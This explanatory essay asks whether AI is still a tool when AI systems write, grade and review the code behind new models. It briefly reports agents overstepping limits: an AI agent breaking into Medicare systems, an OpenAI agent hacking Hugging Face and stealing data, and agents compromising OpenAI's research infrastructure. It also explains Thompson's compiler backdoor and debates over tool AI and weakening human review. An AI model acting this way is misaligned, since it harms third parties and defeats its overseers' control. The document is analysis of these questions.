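# Is AI still a tool when AI systems help build AI?

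## The claim that AI is a tool, and how a model is made

People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) is "just a tool", both on engineering blogs and in debates about regulation. This description reflects the tool framing, the view that an AI system is an instrument and its acts are really those of the people who build or use it. People have challenged the description since about 2025 because AI systems now do much of the work of making new AI systems, including writing code, producing training data, scoring answers and running experiments.

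The sentence contains three claims. The first is that AI carries out what people specify. The second is that people are responsible for the result. The third is that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or be a defendant in court. People who use the sentence seldom separate these claims. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, argues that because AI "only follows the data and rules we give it", any mistake must come from people's errors in building, training or supervising it. It compares blaming the AI to blaming a calculator after typing in the wrong numbers. This argument is risky for anyone who wants to hold people responsible, because people would then seem to have an excuse whenever AI does something other than follow their rules.

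The conclusion can hold even when the premise is false. *We don't need to panic about AI* (Quiggin, 2026) responds to alarm in Australia over a breach of computer security at Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, by an AI agent (software that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions). Suppose someone types a prompt like "find Australian medicine statistics" and the agent breaks into a website to get them. Nobody specified a break-in, so the descriptive claim is false of that act. Yet responsibility still does not lie with a piece of code, as Quiggin argues, and the break-in does not make the software a legal person. Similarly, when a dog chooses to bite someone, the owner pays and the dog is not a party to the case.

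Quiggin compares the break-in to recent telephone outages that left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number, for which the public blamed the companies and not their computers. The comparison is imperfect because an outage is a failure to do what people specified, whereas the break-in succeeded at something nobody specified. That difference could affect what anyone should have foreseen. The comparison also leaves open who is responsible for the break-in: the person who typed the prompt, the company that ran the agent, or the developer of the underlying model.

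Some defenders of the tool framing are instead making a claim about who ought to be in charge. Anoush Margaryan, a professor writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts that AI systems are tools but warns that depending on them and on the logic they encode may diminish people's autonomy. Margaryan wants people "to reclaim the centrality of the human". Facts about engineering can't refute that demand, but they could refute the descriptive claim that AI is a tool. Whether that claim is true depends on what makes something a tool (roughly, that people specify its task, can predict and check its results, and choose its ends) and on how developers make AI systems.

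### How developers make a large language model

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts the weights until the continuations are useful.

Before training can start, engineers need software that spreads the calculation over thousands of chips, feeds them data, saves the state of the run and restarts it when hardware fails. Around 2021, people wrote this software by hand. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the company's work between 2021 and 2023 as people writing code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. Engineers then began pasting short snippets from chatbots into their editors. Later, agents edited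 whole files, and now they run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the shared code.

Several teams at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to hold office hours where researchers could get help from colleagues with a broken experiment. Attendance declined during 2026 and one team stopped holding them, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

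The first and largest round of training, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text. Given a stretch of it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was one in four, about 0.69 if it was one in two, and zero if it was one. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts all the weights very slightly in those directions. After many repetitions, the model can continue a legal brief or a proof, though no one has written rules for doing either.

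OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed", since it results from repeating one simple optimization step on a vast amount of computing power. Pachocki calls the large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. So the descriptive claim that AI is a tool needed qualifying even before AI systems helped build AI, because people specified the training procedure and chose the text but did not specify the resulting behaviour.

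Around 2021, people had also written nearly all of that text. Engineers picked the sources and wrote rules for discarding junk, sometimes adding a small statistical filter. Since then, engineers have also begun using models to generate text, called synthetic data, and to select which documents to keep.

A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. If someone types in a quiz question, it may well continue with another quiz question instead of an answer. Post-training turns this text predictor into a system that follows instructions and completes tasks. In the simpler of its two main methods, the model trains on pairs of a request and a good answer, with the same penalty as in pretraining. Around 2021, paid contractors wrote many of those answers by hand, but today a model often writes them.

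The other way, reinforcement learning, doesn't need example answers. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, either a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of automatic tests. If the model writes sixteen solutions and five pass, training pushes it towards solutions like those five.

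No such test exists for tact, or for a clear explanation of a tax form, so around 2021 developers had people read pairs of answers and pick the better one. Since nobody could read millions of answers, developers trained a second model on these choices and used it to score the rest. A model was already doing most of the scoring, but it imitated human verdicts on particular answers. When developers now train for good behaviour, Pachocki writes, the evaluation is "usually by AI", and the standard may be a written document, a "spec" or "constitution", that sets out how the model should act. People write the document, and a model judges whether an action conforms to it.

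This arrangement can produce behavior its makers did not want, because training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. Pachocki considers the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it relies on training having covered the situations a model will later meet. For example, in the summer of 2026 one of OpenAI's own agents gained access to the internet, then hacked into a system at Hugging Face, an AI company that runs a platform for sharing models, and stole data. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that several days passed before anyone discovered the incident. According to Pachocki, the agents did not try to manipulate people into giving them access, but they crossed other boundaries, against the spirit of the values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

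Evaluation comes next, though developers test throughout. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers tests of whether the model could help someone synthesize a known weapon, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, how far it could speed up AI research, and whether it might cause harm through behaviour nobody intended. Around 2021, researchers wrote the test questions themselves, and people read the responses to questions with no single right answer. Models now do much of that reading. For instance, Anthropic used another copy of Claude to judge how often its coding agent succeeded at employees' tasks.

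Outside evaluators provide a partial check on developers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary is therefore more independent than a company's report on itself, but less independent than an audit that the company cannot edit.

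The decision to release has changed least since 2021. OpenAI states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. For example, in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", within the part on the danger of misaligned models. Human decision-makers can therefore read a model's judgement of the assessment, though this is far from the model deciding on a release.

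### What an AI agent is

A chatbot produces an answer and stops. An agent is the same kind of model running in a loop. Software passes the model a goal, and the model writes an action, such as a command to run or a file to open. The software executes the action and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes the next action, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or a person or a preset limit stops it. Some agents can start further agents and divide the work among them. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, under that person's control and with the consent of both. Calling an AI system an agent does not imply that legal status.

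Agents differ from earlier software in how little people need to specify. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, gives payroll as a contrasting example. A programmer who wanted a payroll file had to specify the query, the validation rules, the output format and the destination, and the program followed those steps. An agent may be told only "Resolve this ticket." People still supply the goal but often leave the method to the agent.

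Anthropic's essay describes the same shift by comparing it to how its employees' responsibilities grow with seniority. A new engineer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude can now work out how to solve an underspecified problem, but its judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps.

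So for much agent work the descriptive claim holds only in a weaker form, in which people specify the ends and leave the means open. Trent does not think this excuses anyone, because when a deployed system takes an action, a human created the conditions that made it possible. It is harder to say whether the responsible person can still fulfill that responsibility. Hron (2026), chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells software to law firms, observes in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* that a lawyer remains accountable for work an AI system does on her behalf, but that nobody has a clear answer to how she can maintain that accountability as the system does more of the work.

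### Recursive self-improvement

If agents can write training code, run experiments and grade models, could they make the next model without people? In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Good's argument and regards the idea as speculative.

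Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The system would choose the research, write the code, prepare the data, run the training and test the result, and the new model would then do the same for its own successor. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is here, which is a fair question, because a model that writes training code helps produce a different model rather than changing its own weights. The improvement is in the company's whole system of models, chips, data and staff.

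Observers also disagree about how to interpret today's partial automation of AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some people see the use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

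The developers say they have not yet reached recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which could also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). METR was uncertain about Claude Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

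In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy offers two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, and Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 says the model does not seem close to that. The second is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of it. Anthropic relied on the second, and on what it expects from future models. The announcement does not mean that AI now directs the research, because research can go twice as fast with people still directing it.

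Both companies say the part still missing is deciding what to work on. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by phase of research, from deciding and designing to analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category during 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. The measure counts tokens, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that implements it, so planning could have more influence on the research than its share of the text suggests. The count is therefore weaker evidence that people still set the direction than OpenAI's direct statement that they do.

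## What makes something a tool rather than an agent

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people still decide what their research is for. Whether that makes their AI systems tools depends on what a tool is, and engineers, philosophers and AI researchers each define the word to suit their own problems. The four conditions below are a working test drawn from their work on instruments, control and agency, and no standards body has adopted them.

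| Condition | It holds when | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| People specify the task | Someone states the job clearly enough that another person could tell whether a given act is part of it | The system does something outside every task that anyone gave it |
| People can predict the kind of result | Someone who knows the system can list in advance the kinds of result it may produce | A result is of a kind that no informed person would have listed |
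| People can check the result or the tool | People can compare the output with the task, or have tested the tool enough to rely on output they don't inspect | People can do neither with the time and skill they have |
| People choose the ends | People decide what the work is for, and can change their minds or stop it | The system pursues an aim nobody gave it, or one that people have withdrawn |

The last condition has the longest history. Martin Heidegger held that setting ends and finding the means to them is a human activity, and he counted tools and machines among the means. The philosopher Deborah Johnson builds on this idea in *Computer systems* (2006). She says a stick becomes a tool when a hunter throws it to bring down an animal, because the stick is then a means to a human end.

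A task is different from the end it serves. A surveyor's task may be to measure a field, while the end is to sell it or build on it. Someone who only assigns tasks may lose control of the ends if the AI system also proposes what to do next and nobody examines the proposals carefully.

The second condition only concerns predicting the kind of result, because people use tools to get results they don't already have. Someone multiplying two nine-digit numbers on a calculator usually can't predict the product, but can predict that it will be a number.

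All four conditions come in degrees, and whether something meets them depends on the job it is doing. A language model may meet all four while translating a letter but fail several while working unsupervised overnight on a company's servers.

### Optimisers, sheepdogs and contractors

Suppose an engineer asks an optimiser, a program that searches through possible designs for one that scores well, for the lightest bracket that will hold fifty kilograms. The program returns a lopsided lattice that no engineer would have drawn. The shape is surprising, but all four conditions still hold. The engineer asked for a bracket, got one, and can hang a weight from it.

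Suppose the simulator that scores the designs has an error that makes very thin struts look strong. The optimiser will probably find a bracket that scores very well but would snap in use. Engineers who know optimisers expect this, and a physical test would reveal the weakness. The problem becomes serious when nobody can run that test, because engineers then have only the score to judge the design by.

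A working sheepdog also does well on the test. The shepherd whistles for left or right, knows roughly what the dog will do, can see where the sheep are and decides which field they go to. But the dog has wants of its own, and if it leaves the flock to chase a hare, the first and fourth conditions fail until it comes back. The test therefore describes a working relationship, so the same dog can be a tool for most of an afternoon but not while it is chasing the hare.

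A human contractor can meet all four conditions, yet nobody would call the contractor a tool. Someone who wants a new kitchen describes it, knows roughly what they will get, can pay an inspector to check it and has chosen what it is for. But the contractor agreed to the job, could have refused it and wants the money for private reasons. So failing a condition counts against calling an AI system a tool in that job, but meeting all four doesn't prove that it is only a tool.

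### A compiler that builds its successor

A compiler translates the source code that people write into machine instructions that a computer can run. Programmers write the compiler for the C language in C. To make a new version, they edit the compiler's source code and compile it with the version they already have, so each version builds the next one.

People still regard a compiler as a tool when it builds its own next version. Programmers decide what the new version should do, write the changes, know that the output will be a translation of what they wrote, and can test it against the definition of the language. Building a successor therefore doesn't by itself stop something from being a tool. Whether it is still a tool depends more on how much of the successor people specified and whether they can check the rest.

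Even with a compiler, something can pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, begins with a harmless example. Suppose a C compiler already accepts "\n" for a new line, and its developers want to add "\v" for a vertical tab. They can't use "\v" in the compiler's source yet, because the existing compiler would reject it. Instead they write 11, the character code for a vertical tab, compile once and install the result. The new compiler accepts "\v", so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". From then on the number is nowhere in the source, and each compiler gets it from the one before. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

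His attack uses the same inheritance. Thompson first altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that inserted both alterations into the output whenever the compiler compiled its own source. This needs a self-reproducing program, one that can print its own text, because the inserted code must include the instructions for inserting it again. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the binary and deletes both alterations from the source. When the installed binary then compiles the clean source, it still produces a corrupted compiler, which corrupts the login program and the next compiler.

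The corrupted compiler is still a tool, but for the attacker. For everyone else, the third condition seems to hold but doesn't, because the source they inspected doesn't match the binary they ran. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. A trained AI model is even harder to inspect, because its weights have no human-readable source.

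David Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, cited in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture, proposes a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary contains no trap, the final output should match it bit for bit. The method restores the third condition, provided that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trap, as it might if the two compilers have a common ancestor.

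### Earning trust by testing the tool

People often rely on a tool without checking each output, and aviation has formal rules for when they may. Engineers who write flight software follow a guideline called DO-178C, which lists objectives for reviewing and testing the software. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing software, when an automated tool meets one of those objectives and nobody verifies its output, the engineers must qualify the tool under a companion document, DO-330. Qualification is meant to provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" the tool replaces, according to a passage of DO-178C reproduced in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

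How strictly a tool must be qualified depends on what it could get wrong and how critical the flight software is. A tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software could insert an error, so it must reach level 1, the most demanding of five, for the most critical of the four software classes, and level 4 for the least critical. Other tools can only fail to detect an error. If engineers use such a tool's results to justify reducing other checks, Rapita Systems lists it at level 4 for the two most critical classes and level 5 for the other two.

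The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, recognises both documents in *AMC 20-115D*, but it can approve another method that is equally safe. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, describes DO-330 as independent of any one industry, so that each industry can set its own criteria for when a tool needs qualifying.

By these criteria, a coding agent whose changes go into flight software without anyone reading them would belong in the strictest category. An AI reviewer whose approval replaced a human review would belong with the tools that can miss an error. Both would count as tools, because *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification*, a textbook chapter, defines a software tool by its use in developing, transforming, testing or analysing other software and sets no limit on how much the tool does. But qualification begins with requirements that engineers write in advance and can test, and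 it is hard to see what those would be for an agent told only to "Resolve this ticket."

Testing also works better against accidents than against sabotage. Thompson's corrupted login program would have passed any number of ordinary tests, because it misbehaved only when someone typed the secret password.

### Moral entities, owned servants and artificial agents

Philosophers have mostly asked whether a computer system can be a *moral* agent, something whose acts can themselves be right or wrong. Johnson argues that it can't, based on what she calls the traditional account of action, which has five conditions. The agent has an internal state of beliefs, desires and an intention to act; the agent's body does something; the internal state causes that behaviour; the behaviour has an outward effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computer systems can meet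 the last four. For example, a computer's internal state can cause a signal that switches off a patient's life support. But she thinks computers lack mental states, above all an intention to act that arises from freedom.

Johnson calls computer systems "moral entities but not moral agents", and she doesn't consider them morally neutral. Designers build an artefact to respond to inputs in certain ways, which she calls the artefact's intentionality. In her example, a landmine kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She thinks moral evaluation should cover the designer, the artefact and the user, because all three are part of what happened.

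Johnson then tests her view on a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each and learns which techniques work best. Over time, neither its designer nor its user can know precisely how it does this. She says this makes no difference, because "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn". People who release such a program are just taking a risk with consequences they can't foresee.

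That seems right about responsibility. But it gives less support to describing AI as a tool, because specifying how a language model learns doesn't specify what it will do. Her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents is also stronger than her argument for it. She concedes that some computers may be non-deterministic, but replies that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom. That is a reason to doubt machine freedom, but it doesn't show that machine freedom is impossible.

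In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) puts more weight on ownership. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and by "robots" she meant digital assistants as well as machines with legs or wheels. She has since said, in the *Imaginary Worlds* podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*, that she regrets the title because people can't separate the word "slave" from the enslavement of human beings.

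Bryson argues that people design, make, own and operate these machines. They set a machine's goals either directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence. If a robot does damage, the operator is normally at fault, or the manufacturer if it was badly made, as with any other tool. Speaking this way also has a practical purpose, she says, because organisations gain when people blame the machine. For example, when a train skips its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport, so the railway's responsibility to its passengers is reduced to what its machines can do.

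Bryson is willing to call a digital assistant an agent. In Freedom to Tinker's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, she defines an agent as something that changes its environment, as a chemical agent does, and a moral agent as something that society holds responsible for the changes. On this view, moral agency depends partly on what a society decides, so no discovery about what AI systems can do would refute her proposal that machines shouldn't be moral agents.

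Her factual premise is easier to attack. She points out that, however indirect human control becomes, robots would not exist without deliberate human decisions to create them. But people can deliberately create something without determining its goals, as parents do.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, leave minds and freedom out of the definition altogether. They count something as an agent if it has three properties:

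- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether it has them depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features someone chooses to observe. Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. A drug pump that exceeded a set dose could therefore, in principle, count as an evil agent. It would not be to blame, because Floridi and Sanders treat morality and responsibility as separate questions. Under their approach, animals and organisations can also be moral agents, which would include the sheepdog.

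Whether an AI system looks like a tool or an agent depends heavily on the level at which we examine it. A language model with fixed weights, viewed one reply at a time, only responds to prompts. An agent built on the same model keeps working for hours after a single request and writes notes that change how it handles later steps. At the level of a company's whole training operation, the weights change too.

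Johnson and Miller (2008) reply to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. Johnson objects that levels of abstraction that cut the machine off from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to moral agency. Another response, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), considers whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. If it could, there would be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

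By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, a tool can also be an agent. A spam filter that revises its own rules overnight has all three properties they require of an agent. It also meets the four conditions for a tool, since people set its task and purpose, know that it will sort messages, and can look in the spam folder.

### The dispute over "tool AI"

In debates about AI safety, "tool" has a narrower meaning, which Karnofsky (2012) introduced to a wide audience. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell didn't recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent.

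In Karnofsky's sense, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then displays the answer in a form people can use. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. If the calculation is a separate step in the code, programmers can choose whether the program then displays the result or acts on it. Karnofsky thought that even an AI far more capable than people could run in this tool mode, and that it would be much safer because it would have no reason to trick anyone. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to him, illustrates the idea with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI offers two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases, and people choose between them.

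He also argued that a tool AI could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, producing a new tool AI. This is similar to the compiler case. He accepted that people might give a tool more autonomy in collecting data by dropping particular steps of human review once those steps had clearly worked as intended.

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement wouldn't last. Branwen's first reason is economic. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of decisions unless the overseer is removed. Overseers may also stop being useful. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007, by Branwen's account, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes by the opposing team's human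 player, sometimes as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Branwen's second reason is that agents learn better. An AI that can act may choose which data to learn from, how fast to learn, how long to compute and even how to design its own network. Branwen adds that making a good tool AI might require another AI, which could itself be dangerous. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the summary people read leaves out an important drawback, or if they trust the system so much that they stop reading.

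Events since then have mostly supported Branwen's argument. Coding agents now run the code they write, and much of AI research consists of the choices Branwen listed. Karnofsky's engineering point still holds, because developers can build systems that only advise, though they have had strong commercial reasons not to.

His distinction also fits the ordinary meaning of "tool" poorly. A thermostat acts on its own calculation, yet people call it a tool. An adviser that only displays text fails the third condition if its plans run to ten thousand steps that nobody can follow.

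### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known recent defence of the tool framing in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they present their claim that AI is normal technology as a description of the present, a prediction and a recommendation. They expect AI's largest effects on the economy and society to take decades, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI systems.

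This view is more careful than "just a tool", and critics can challenge its description, prediction and recommendation separately. A surprising act by an AI agent might weaken the description without weakening the recommendation that people should stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also warn that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable", so surprises alone wouldn't refute their view. The prediction is more vulnerable because it holds only if people keep enough control, and enough ability to check the work, as AI systems do more of it.

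The latest statement of the view concedes more to those who expect rapid change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and set out four theses, none of which contains the word "tool". The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on AI's capabilities. The third is that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs many defences against AI's risks, especially resilience, and that alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) is only one of them.

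Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to test claims about recursive self-improvement instead of dismissing them. They object that most existing tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, where AI has advanced fastest. They have begun giving agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers, and the team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models.

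The rejections suggest that people still have to supply much of the judgement in research, which fits the fourth condition for now. But if people choose the ends only because AI systems are bad at choosing them, the condition could fail as the systems improve, unless developers keep that choice for themselves.

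## AI systems writing and reviewing the code behind new models

A new model depends on ordinary software, including the programs that prepare its data, run its training and test the result. AI agents now write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, and at Anthropic they also do much of the reviewing. This makes two of the four conditions for a tool harder to meet: that people specify the task, and that they can check the result or the tool.

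### From a goal to merged code

Suppose an engineer wants training runs to restart faster after a chip fails. She describes the goal to a coding agent, which searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the company's shared code.

Nearly every pull request at Anthropic gets an automated review, and Anthropic's customer documentation describes the steps. Several agents examine the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. Another step checks each suspected bug against what the code does, to filter out false alarms. The software then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and comments on the relevant lines.

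Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. In one case, the AI reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a live service from authenticating its users. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

Approval is the last step before a pull request is merged. In March, Anthropic wrote that its AI reviewer would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By July, this was no longer true for all of its code. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, described their review process to the programmer Simon Willison in Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. "Code owners" must read and approve every change to the most critical parts of the product, but Claude now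 does the whole review for changes to the outer layers. Wu said the team was moving towards "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop".

The first step is changing too. Claude Tag, an agent that works inside a company's chat channels, can follow a standing instruction to watch for bug reports, write a fix for each one and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. Wu told Willison that it now lands 65% of her product engineering team's pull requests, though some of those begin with a direct request. With a standing instruction, a person specifies a kind of task once and the agent finds the instances, so nobody has to decide whether each bug is worth fixing. The first condition still holds, because anyone could tell whether a given change fixes the reported bug.

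### How much of the code AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into production, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines that the company can attribute to Claude. It leaves out scripts and experimental code, and Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more with those included. Even for merged code, the figure is probably too low, because the attribution records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic programs rather than people. "Wrote" is an engineering label here and doesn't settle who, if anyone, owns the copyright.

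The 80% figure covers Anthropic's products as well as its research, so the share for training code alone could be higher or lower. It is also a count of lines, so a line that sets the colour of a button counts as much as one that sets how quickly a model's weights change.

Google's figure is similar. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that Google put its share at 75% and that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year. Google's share had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, and the company says human developers review the generated code. Companies may count differently, for instance when an engineer accepts a suggestion and then edits it, so the gap between 75% and 80% means little. In July, Google's chief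 executive gave an example instead of a new share, saying in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year restructuring of code in three months.

AI could write a high share of a company's code without the company producing more, if it only replaced human typing. At Anthropic, output has grown as well. Lines of code merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since line counts measure quantity, not quality.

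Anthropic has some evidence about the quality of AI coding. It had a Claude model read records of coding sessions and count a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days.

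This measure is weakened by the fact that a Claude model might share the blind spots of the Claude agent it is judging. A session record also can't show a fault that appears a month later. But Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less often for a year, as one would expect if the success rate were really rising. Staff disagree about how easy the code is for another engineer to build on. Many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring.

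### A model "instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to the post, early versions helped the team debug the training, manage the deployment and interpret test results.

According to the post, researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns throughout it and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that helped them compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used it to adapt the harness, the software that connects the model to files and commands. When users ran into odd failures, Codex helped find bugs in how the harness presented context to the model and explain why the system so rarely reused stored results. During the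 launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

One researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to detect clarifying questions, signs of progress and happy or unhappy replies from users, ran them over all the session logs and reported its conclusions. So the model helped measure its own usefulness, although a person had asked the question.

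OpenAI did not say that the model chose its own design, training data or goals, or decided when to train or release anything. It also did not estimate how much longer the work would have taken without Codex. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines saying Codex "built itself" an overstatement, because other software companies were already using AI for similar tasks.

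That objection is fair, but these ordinary tasks have an unusual result. When an agent fixes a bug in a training run, the company gets a different model, which may then work on the next one, whereas fixing a bug in a shop's payment page only improves the page. GPT-5.3-Codex is a successor model, meaning a later model whose code, data, training or testing was partly the work of an earlier one. The word "itself" is misleading, because early versions helped people build later versions, much as each C compiler builds the next.

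### How much faster engineers work

Surveys are one way to estimate how much more engineers get done if they merge eight times as much code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the newest model, as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In late 2025, 132 of its engineers had reported a 50% productivity boost, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. Better models may explain much of the difference, but the two surveys asked different groups of people.

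Anthropic's February risk report cited an earlier staff survey, but METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

That research began with a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerns the models of early 2025, but the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to discount surveys.

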